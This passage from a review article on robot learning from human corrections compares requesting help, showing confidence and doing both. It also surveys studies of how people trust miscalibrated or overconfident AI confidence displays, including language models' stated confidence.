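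Corrections alone did as well as corrections combined with requests, with 156 fewer demonstrations. However, the learner had to make each mistake before the teacher could correct it, and it had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 for the combined method. Adding requests took 156 more demonstrations and avoided 90 collisions, which is worthwhile if a collision is worse than about 1.7 extra demonstrations. Corrections alone also required the teacher's full attention, and the researchers slowed the simulator from five frames a second to two so that she could make corrections accurately.

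The only teacher was one of the two researchers. In the first condition, she chose demonstrations without seeing the learner's confidence, so the experiment shows that the learner's requests worked better than the choices of a teacher who lacked this information. Grollman's approach, which shows the learner's certainty and leaves the choice to the teacher, would have been a useful sixth condition.

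### What should trigger a request?

*EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) lets the learner act only if the networks in an ensemble agree closely and their average action is close to the expert's. A fixed limit on the distance from the expert's action would be too strict on an open road and too loose beside a wall. Experts usually stay away from danger, so the method treats unfamiliar situations as potentially dangerous.

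This rule needs an action from the expert at every step, to compare with the learner's or to carry out instead. That was easy in the simulated pendulum task, where the expert was a control program, but a human teacher would have to stay at the controls the whole time. Later comparisons often use only the first condition, disagreement within the ensemble.

Familiar situations can be risky too. Moving a spoon close to someone's mouth leaves little room for error, however many demonstrations the robot has seen. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore adds risk as a second trigger, so the robot requests help if either novelty or risk is too high. Ensemble disagreement measures novelty. Risk is 1 − Q, where Q is a network's estimate of roughly the chance that the policy will complete the task from its current situation.

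The supervisor sets a budget α, the share of time steps at which she is willing to receive requests. The software sets thresholds for novelty and risk so that only a share α of past situations exceeded each one. Exceeding either threshold triggers a request, so with α at 5%, between 5% and 10% of past situations would have triggered one, depending on how often both were exceeded together. The budget limits her work, but it isn't based on how much help the robot needs. If the policy would fail from 30% of situations, a 5% budget would leave most of them without a request.

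ThriftyDAgger also has a stricter test for handing control back than for requesting help, because frequent switching is tiring. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as

B = C · (L + I)

The teacher's burden is C × (L + I), where C is the number of times control passes to her, L is the number of time steps lost in switching to her and back, and I is the number of actions she takes each time. If L is 10, four takeovers of 20 actions give a burden of 120, while two takeovers of 40 actions give a burden of 100 for the same 80 actions of correction.

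In a user study of ThriftyDAgger, ten people supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. ThriftyDAgger improved human performance by 58% and robot performance by 80% over the next best algorithm, and participants reported less mental load and frustration. The sample is small, but this is some of the best evidence for well-chosen requests because the participants had other work to do. The study compared ThriftyDAgger with other correction algorithms, so it doesn't show how requests compare with a confidence display.

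### Asking a question before asking for a takeover

Sometimes the robot needs information that only the user has. For example, a left-handed user might tell it to put a block in the hole on her "dominant-hand side". Taking over the controls would be a slow way for her to show it which side she means. The system in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (February 2026) can ask her instead.

The policy proposes ten sequences of actions, and a learned model predicts what the cameras would record after each. A vision-language model describes these outcomes and rates how well each matches the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal calibration then selects a set of options that should include every correct one at least 85% of the time. If the set contains a single action sequence, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks the user a question. If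 it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the user to take over.

The table shows the average share of each run in which a person intervened.

| Task | Questions and takeover requests | Human-gated correction | Ensemble-gated correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup in a bin | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Insert a block in a hole | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Put a nut on a peg, simulated | 0.058 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

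False alarms may partly explain the ensemble's high rate on the block task, because the policy had learned to use both the left and right holes.

The low rates in the first column depend on counting each question as a single step, although a person takes much longer than one robot time step to read and answer it. On the block task, where the new system beat human-gated correction by only 0.01, a more realistic count could reverse the order. However, the human-gated figures exclude the time the operator spent watching, which requests for help are meant to save.

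After retraining, the new system succeeded on 80% of ambiguous instructions in the cup task, compared with 55% for human-gated correction and 50% for ensemble-gated correction. Some of this advantage comes from asking which bin the user meant, which the other two methods couldn't do. The experiment tested the robot on 40 instructions but did not compare how different users responded to its questions.

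### When is a takeover most useful for learning?

The best moment to prevent a failure may not be the best moment to start a demonstration. In *TimelyDAgger*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of takeover timing on a simulated drawer task in which the robot could open the drawer but struggled to grasp an object in an unfamiliar position. An expert program took over at one of six fixed times, and the team retrained the policy on the same number of expert actions for each one. The retrained policy succeeded 42% of the time when the expert took over immediately and 78% when it took over at step 80. Taking over too early fills much of the training data with things the robot can already do.

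Their method, released in September 2026, requests help when the policy's internal features differ too much from those in successful demonstrations. It then uses the expert's first actions to judge the timing. If she starts by undoing the robot's last movement, the request probably came too late. If the policy would have done nearly the same as she did, it probably came too early. The software updates the threshold γ accordingly:

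new γ = γ · e^(−βy)

Here y is 1 for a late request, −1 for an early one and 0 otherwise, and β sets the size of the adjustment. With β = 0.1, a late request lowers the threshold by about 10%, so the next request comes sooner. The teacher can therefore adjust the timing by doing the task, without looking at the score.

TimelyDAgger produced the best retrained policy in 13 of 15 combinations of task and model. In these simulations, though, a program acted as the expert, and a rule that waited for a failure stood in for human-gated correction. That rule did worse than recording complete demonstrations in 12 of the 15 cases. This shows that taking over late can lead to a worse policy, but not that people would take over as late as the rule did. Participants in *Q-OIL* often waited until the robot had stalled, which suggests that some would. On a real cable-insertion task, TimelyDAgger again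 did best, but the reported results come from selected sequences of 30 trials per method.

### Letting an agent decide when to intervene

*UniIntervene++* (October 2026) leaves most interventions to software. Its robots learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. An intervention agent can leave control with the learner's policy, steer the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a task-specific plan called CodePolicy, which combines basic movements such as gripping and holding. The agent learns from experience which option works best, with a penalty for using assistance. It also sometimes makes the policy run unaided, because constant help would hide whether the policy had improved.

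Across five real tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 89.67% of attempts. People controlled the robot for 0.77% of training steps, compared with 54.03% for HIL-SERL, an earlier method in which an operator makes the corrections. But some form of intervention, almost all of it automated, was active for 56.04% of steps. Success fell to zero on both tasks where the team removed CodePolicy, so the method relies heavily on a workable fallback plan.

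A person could still take over for safety, and did so mainly early in training. The 0.77% includes only the time that person had control. If someone has to watch in case the robot does something dangerous, the method saves much less human attention than this figure suggests.

### The cost of waiting for a request

A learner that is confident but wrong doesn't ask for help. Suppose the warning light from the previous section, which came on before 35 of 50 failures, made the learner request help instead. The other 15 failures would happen without a request. A supervisor who was also watching and could spot 60% of those would miss six, but one who had turned to other work would miss them all. Confidence-Based Autonomy lets the teacher correct these mistakes only if she is there to see them.

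False alarms are also more disruptive when the learner asks for help than when it shows its confidence. In the same example, the light came on 190 times when the robot would have succeeded. A supervisor can ignore a false reading on a display after a glance, but a false request stops the robot until she responds. Conflicting demonstrations can make this worse, because the learner may never become confident enough to stop asking. Chernova and Veloso addressed this with an extension that lets the policy treat both of the conflicting actions as valid.

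With several robots, requests for help can overlap. If each of ten robots independently needs help 5% of the time, two or more will need it at once about 9% of the time. If each needs help 20% of the time, this rises to 62%. Overlap is a bigger problem for a car on a motorway, which can't wait its turn, than for a robot arm at a table, which usually can.

### What a question tells the teacher

A request for help can also show the teacher where the learner's model is uncertain, which is why Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz describe queries as a form of transparency in *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*. They tested this in a 2010 pilot in which nine people taught a humanoid robot, Simon, to recognise four symbols made from pairs of paper shapes, such as a "snowman" with a small circle above a large one.

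After each example, Simon's software chose the new pair that would best separate the remaining candidate rules. The robot couldn't speak, so it pointed at the piece to replace, looked towards a group of shapes and lit its ears in the colour it needed. It also shrugged when it was unsure of an answer. Seven participants saw these gestures, but only two understood the queries.

| Group | People | Accuracy of what Simon learned | Teaching time |
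|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the queries | 2 | 93.75% | 20.33 min |
| Saw no queries or shrugs | 2 | 79.52% | 24.56 min |
| Saw the queries but misread them | 5 | 70.76% | 31.94 min |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Chao and colleagues also grouped the seven participants after the experiment by who had understood, so the two successful teachers may have been better at teaching anyway. Elsewhere they report an average of 70.76% for the other two groups combined, which makes the gap between those two groups uncertain.

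The misunderstandings may have done harm. Nearly 30% of the examples from people who misread the queries taught Simon nothing new, compared with about 16% of those from people who saw no gestures. Chao and colleagues suggest that the teachers who misread the queries stopped keeping track of their examples because the robot seemed to be doing it for them.

Even the two who understood the queries wanted more control. One felt an urge to "disobey" the robot and sometimes answered out of pity. The other let Simon lead, but when the questions stopped, doubted that it had finished and tested it repeatedly. The two people who saw no gestures instead wanted the robot to ask questions or tell them what it didn't understand.

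One way to restore the balance is to change when the robot asks questions. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) describe three versions: one asks at every turn, another only under certain conditions, and a third only when the teacher invites a question. The third version lets the teacher choose the timing but still uses the learner's knowledge of what to ask.

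The type of question matters too. Cakmak and Thomaz's *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* distinguishes questions about labels, demonstrations and features. A robot might ask whether a particular arrangement is a snowman, ask to see one, or ask whether colour matters. A teacher who sees only a bar showing low confidence has to work out which kind of information would help.

### Showing, asking or both

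Two experiments described earlier suggest that a display and a request work better together. Mullen and colleagues' participants taught more efficiently with both a picture and a prompt than with either alone, and drivers who had seen the heartbeat display responded more safely to the same takeover request. A person called without warning has to work out what is happening before helping. But neither experiment used corrections to train a policy, so they didn't test whether the combination improves what the robot learns.

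*ASkDAgger* (2025) combines asking for help with showing confidence. When the learner asks for help, it shows the teacher its planned action and indicates that it is uncertain. The teacher can approve or relabel the plan, and the method uses her answer for training. Approving a good plan should take less effort than demonstrating it again. The method can also adjust its threshold to reach a chosen sensitivity, which is the share of failures for which the learner asks for help. Estimating this share requires counting the failures where the learner didn't ask, so someone or something has to check some of the runs it was confident about.

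The table compares the three approaches and the people who tested them.

| Approach | What prompts the teacher to help | What happens if the learner is confidently wrong | Experiments with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing | Her own judgement, informed by the display | She may notice if she is watching the robot | Coverage labels with 30 novices; the Tetris graphs with 51 people |
| Asking | A threshold | The robot doesn't call her | ThriftyDAgger with 10 people; Confidence-Based Autonomy with one of its creators |
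| Both | A threshold or her own judgement | The robot doesn't call her, but she may notice if she is watching | The heartbeat display with 34 drivers; Simon's queries and shrugs with 9 people |

None of these experiments compares showing the teacher a score with using the same score to trigger requests for help. Much of the newer evidence for requests also comes from program-controlled experts or from comparisons between robot systems. Such studies can measure how often a method triggers a request and how well the retrained policy performs, but not whether a busy person would understand the request, answer it well or start ignoring requests after repeated false alarms.

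## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong?

Displays and requests for help can both fail when the learner is confident in a situation that its training data don't cover. Suppose a robot that has learned to pick up ceramic cups reaches for a glass one with full confidence. The display stays green, so the teacher looks away and misses the failure. A reading that is too low causes under-trust, and the teacher takes over from a policy that would have succeeded.

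### What a green light can hide

Suppose the robot meets 100 situations and would fail in 10 of them. The display flags 20 as uncertain, including 6 of the failures. It shows the other 80 in green, and 4 of those end in failure.

| What the teacher does | Situations checked | Failures caught | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the flagged situations | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| Checks the same number at random | 20 | 2 on average | 8 on average |
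| Watches everything and notices 70% of failures | 100 | 7 | 3 |

If the teacher has time for only 20 checks, the display triples the number of failures she catches. But if she would otherwise have watched everything, she does slightly worse by paying less attention when the display is green.

The four failures she misses may also share a cause. If they all involve glass cups, she never corrects one, so the training data never gain an example with glass. Suppose her corrections fix five of the six flagged failures. Of the five failures that remain, four are green, so the display now flags 20% of failures instead of 60%, even if the score works as before. In Confidence-Based Autonomy, the cars trained only on the demonstrations they requested had a similar problem.

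As a precaution, the teacher can check a few green situations too. With 15 flagged checks and 5 green ones, she catches an average of 4.75 failures per hundred situations instead of 6, but she has a 23% chance of finding a green failure in each hundred situations and a 93% chance of finding at least one over a thousand. Seeing such a failure, like a glass cup slipping, tells her what to demonstrate.

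### When displayed confidence is too high or too low

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) showed people an AI's prediction along with its confidence in that prediction. People trusted the AI more when its confidence was above 80% and less when it was below 60%, but their final decisions did not become more accurate.

Rejecting doubtful advice helps only if the person knows something the AI doesn't. Suppose an AI is right 55% of the time when its confidence is low. If the person is also right 55% of the time in those cases, her accuracy is the same whichever answer she uses. If she is right 75% of the time, overruling the AI raises accuracy in those cases by 20 percentage points. The same applies to a teacher who takes over from a robot.

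Similarly, in *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), participants who saw the AI's confidence accepted wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy did not change significantly.

*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) tested what happens when an AI's displayed confidence is wrong. Participants decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right 65.1% of the time. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI followed a script and was right 70% of the time in every group. Only its average confidence differed between groups, at 60%, 70% or 80%.

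In the first experiment, nobody told participants whether the AI's answers or its confidence were accurate. Those with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong advice, and those with the underconfident AI rejected more correct advice. Both groups gained less from the AI than the group whose AI had accurate confidence, and most people did not notice that the confidence was wrong.

That is understandable, because participants had only ten practice photos and no answers to check them against. Even with the answers, they could have learned very little from ten attempts. A system that is right 70% of the time will get between five and nine right in 92% of batches of ten. A teacher would need to watch about 84 attempts before the difference between 70% and 80% accuracy was twice the standard error of her estimate.

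In the second experiment, the researchers told each group whether its AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Participants also learned which practice answers were right and how accurate the AI had been overall.

| What participants learned about the AI | How often they adopted its advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 44.9% | 7.0 points |
| Well calibrated | 58.8% | 12.5 points |
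| Overconfident | 46.1% | 8.0 points |

The information helped people notice the miscalibration, but none of the three groups gained significantly more accuracy than its counterpart in the first experiment. People with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often than their counterparts did, but they also rejected correct advice more often. They trusted the AI's answers less than people with the well-calibrated AI did, although both AIs' answers were equally good.

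The wording may have made this worse. To explain overconfidence, the researchers described an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. The group with the underconfident AI had reason to rely on it more than its stated confidence would justify, but adopted its advice least often. People seem to have taken any fault in the confidence figure as a sign that the whole system was poor. A supervisor who hears that a robot "tends to be overconfident" might likewise take over more often in all situations, including those the robot handles well.

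Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a much larger effect on accuracy. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with scripted AI advice that was right half the time. Each piece of advice had a label giving the AI's confidence as high, medium or low. The label matched the advice on eight puzzles (high for right answers, low for wrong ones), was reversed on seven, and was medium on the other five.

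Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw advice with a matching label, but by only 2 points when the label was reversed. These misleading labels caused both over-trust and under-trust. Fregosi and colleagues measured under-trust with a ratio that rises above 1 when people who started with a wrong answer reject correct advice more often than they accept it. The ratio was 0.54 with matching labels and 6.29 with misleading ones. This suggests that a display that wrongly signals doubt can lead people to reject much of the correct advice they receive.

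Some of the 20-point gain may have come from differences between the puzzles. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so the puzzles with matching labels could have been easier to get right with advice. Each label was also either completely right or completely wrong, which is more extreme than a typical miscalibrated score.

Participants rated advice with matching labels as slightly more useful than advice with mismatched labels (2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch but couldn't explain it. The gap could also have arisen if a larger share of the matching labels were "high", because advice labelled "high" scored 2.48 and advice labelled "low" scored 1.87.

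All of these experiments used one-off decisions. A participant who wrongly accepted an answer got one question wrong, and the AI did not change as a result. A teacher who wrongly trusts a policy also fails to correct it, so the mistake can reappear after retraining.

### Confidence that a language model states

A language model can state its confidence in words or as a number, and the format can change how much confidence it reports. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it had the option to abstain, and 80% when it chose a number.

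*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared several models' stated confidence with their accuracy on a test with ten answer options per question. The models were right 16–29% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher. It was also 25 to 60 points higher than the probabilities they assigned to their answers internally. These models were weak at this test, and stronger ones may have a smaller gap. Still, a designer who asks a model for a percentage may not get the same figure as one who reads its internal probabilities.

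*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) examines how people respond when language models express confidence. It also cites earlier findings that models answering in English are less accurate when they use words that signal certainty, so a person who trusts such wording more would put more trust in the less accurate answers.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in a model's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cautions that people may also trust a precise number too much, even if it is well calibrated on average, but its experiments didn't test this.

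### Can people learn to discount a display?

People can learn from experience that a confidence figure tends to be too high or too low. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people brief animations of coloured dots. An AI then named the more common colour and gave its confidence. The two colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the AI's confidence could help participants judge whether it was right. After each of the 50 trials, they found out whether they had judged correctly.

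| AI's confidence | Best cut-off for trusting it | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 50%, trusting it below | 42% | 69% |

With feedback, participants learned to correct almost perfectly for confidence that was too high or too low. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. In the last 20 trials, 44% of the participants shown reversed confidence still scored 60% or less, compared with under 15% in each of the other groups.

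Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If the AI reports confidence c, the person believes that its chance of being right is v:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c))

Here b is her general trust in the AI, and w is how much she responds to its confidence. After each trial, she compares v with the result g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

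new b = b + α(g − v)

new w = w + α(g − v) · log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rate α sets the size of each adjustment. On average, participants started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they took a reported 90% to mean about 89%. If α is 0.18, one wrong answer from the AI at 90% confidence lowers a person's estimate for the next 90% reading from 89% to 76%, while a right answer raises it by only about one point.

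A supervisor learns far more from a confident failure than from a confident success. But if she looks away whenever the display shows high confidence, she will miss many of those failures. She mostly sees what happens after low readings, so she can learn that the display is too cautious but has little chance to learn that it is too confident. Participants in this experiment, however, got feedback on every trial, whatever the AI's confidence.

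Their task was also easier because the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Based on the published settings, its AUROC was above 0.99, compared with an average of 0.866 for the best score in Lee and Har's simulated tests. Participants only had to find the right cut-off. If the robot's confidence is 95% for both a glass cup and a ceramic one, no cut-off will help a teacher tell them apart.

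### Judging whether a correction worked

A teacher also has to decide whether the retrained policy is better than the old one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied this decision with 280 people online. Participants watched a software agent move around a grid, where it gained points for blue and green balls and lost them for red balls, lava and each step. In each of five rounds, they corrected its moves and the software then proposed an updated policy.

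The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent worse. One group received each update without comparing policies. The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side, then chose which to keep. Depending on the group, the comparison used the board on which they had just given corrections, a random board, or the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

In the group that received every update automatically, 65% of updates improved the agent's average score across 18 test boards. When an update made the agent worse overall, people who saw both policies on the corrected board kept the better, older policy only 42% of the time. People who saw the board with the biggest difference between the policies chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

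Solomon and colleagues explain the poor result as a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. Another explanation is that participants may have judged updates only by the board on which they had given corrections. In the automatic group, 74% of updates improved the score on that board, compared with 65% across all boards, so at least a quarter of the updates that didn't help overall must have helped on the corrected board. Someone who saw only that board could have judged the results there accurately and still chosen the worse policy. A teacher who corrects a robot at one table and then tests it at the same table has the same problem.

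Viewing the biggest difference also led to better final agents, which averaged 9.77 points, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the automatic group. In the big-difference group only, people who chose to let the agent play for their bonus had better agents than those who chose to play themselves. But people who saw the corrected board rated the comparison higher for showing the effect of their feedback, even though that comparison was less useful for spotting harmful updates.

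The results are probably less certain than they look. The test statistics are too large to come from one result per person, so the analysis must have counted each person's choices as separate observations. The experiment also simplified correction, because the software picked each update from six policies trained in advance instead of training on the participant's corrections. To find the most revealing board, the software needed the correct scoring rule and had to run both policies on many boards, which would be slow on a real robot.

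Participants in this experiment saw no confidence display, but such a display could reinforce the assumption that an update helped. Even bad corrections can lower an ensemble's disagreement, so a teacher who already expects an improvement might see a rise in displayed confidence that seems to confirm it.

### Recalibrating the display

The most direct remedy is to correct the number before anyone sees it. If a robot succeeds in only 70 of 100 runs that the display marks as 90%, the software can change future readings of 90% to 70%. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested whether people respond to such corrections in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025). In one task, 150 participants saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 participants saw the predicted chance that borrowers would repay and decided whether to approve their loans.

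Recalibration reduced the average gap between the predicted and actual rates from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain, and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans. But it had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the model, or on how closely their decisions followed its predictions.

Recalibration may still help. Nizri and colleagues used a correlation to measure how closely decisions followed predictions, and a correlation stays the same if every prediction rises by ten points and people's decisions shift with it. A person could therefore follow an overconfident model as closely as an accurate one and make worse decisions. In the photo experiment, which measured accuracy directly, a ten-point error lowered accuracy.

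Nizri and colleagues also tried adjusting the calibrated numbers for the way people perceive probabilities. In the version of prospect theory they used, a stated probability p feels like

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, a stated 90% feels like 79%. To make something feel like 90%, the display would have to show about 97%, and the study's approximation gives almost 100%. Participants' decisions followed these adjusted numbers more closely than the calibrated ones. On a robot, though, the adjusted display would show near certainty for actions that fail one time in ten, so a supervisor might reasonably stop watching.

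Even a perfectly calibrated display would not reveal the four hidden failures in the example at the start of this section. It could mark the 80 green situations as 95% and the 20 flagged ones as 70%, and both figures would be correct, since 76 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 succeed. The glass cups would still look like all the other green situations, and the display would need different information to separate them.

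### Adding data support, warnings or past errors

Data support could provide that information. Suppose three of the four green failures are far from the training data, along with nine of the 76 green successes. If the display marks those 12 situations as unfamiliar and the teacher checks them as well as the 20 flagged ones, she makes 32 checks and catches nine of the ten failures. If 38 green successes look unfamiliar instead of nine, she needs 41 extra checks to catch the same three failures, which is little better than checking green situations at random.

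In Lee and Har's simulated tests, some successful runs looked unfamiliar. The evidence from teachers is indirect. The object-sorting study showed teachers coverage labels but not the robot's confidence, so it didn't test whether a support reading stops people from trusting a misleading confidence figure.

Another approach is to warn people when they seem to trust the system too much. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed that does this with language models. Its software estimates the person's trust, H, and the system's trustworthiness, M. If H − M exceeds a threshold, the person sees a warning and the language model receives a new prompt. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, this happens when H is 0.9 and M is 0.7. Such warnings are more targeted than telling people once that a system is overconfident. But if the software calculates M from the same confidence scores, M will also be high for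 the glass cup, and no warning will appear.

Showing people the system's past errors has had mixed results. In the photo experiment, participants who saw the errors from ten practice tasks learned that the AI was miscalibrated but did not make better decisions. Li and Steyvers's participants improved a great deal over 50 trials with feedback, but they had more examples and didn't have to weigh the AI's answer against their own knowledge. Solomon and colleagues' study came closest to repeated correction, and its results suggest that the choice of examples matters. A robot's software could replay recent runs in which the robot was confident but failed, since these are the cases most likely to correct the teacher's trust.

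### Asking for the teacher's judgement first

A teacher who commits to her own prediction before the display appears has something to compare it with, but this doesn't by itself prevent over-trust. Participants in the photo and logic-puzzle experiments always gave their own answer first, and misleading confidence still changed their final answers. Because every participant answered first, those experiments can't show whether over-trust would have been worse without that step.

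The teacher's own confidence also has to be reasonably accurate. *Are You Really Sure?* reports that people found it extremely hard to reach the right final answer when their confidence and the AI's were both inaccurate. Cheatle and Banks (2026) found that people doing a diagnostic task judged their own accuracy less well when a computer took over part of the work.

Displayed confidence can also affect a person's self-confidence, which moved towards the AI's in a randomised experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues (2025, *As Confidence Aligns*). An overconfident robot might therefore make a supervisor too sure of her own judgement. Recording her prediction before she sees the display would at least preserve an independent opinion, which the software could later compare with what the robot did. This is practical for recorded runs, where the software can pause the replay before a grasp and prompt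 her to predict whether it will hold. It is harder during a live run because the robot may drop the object before she answers.
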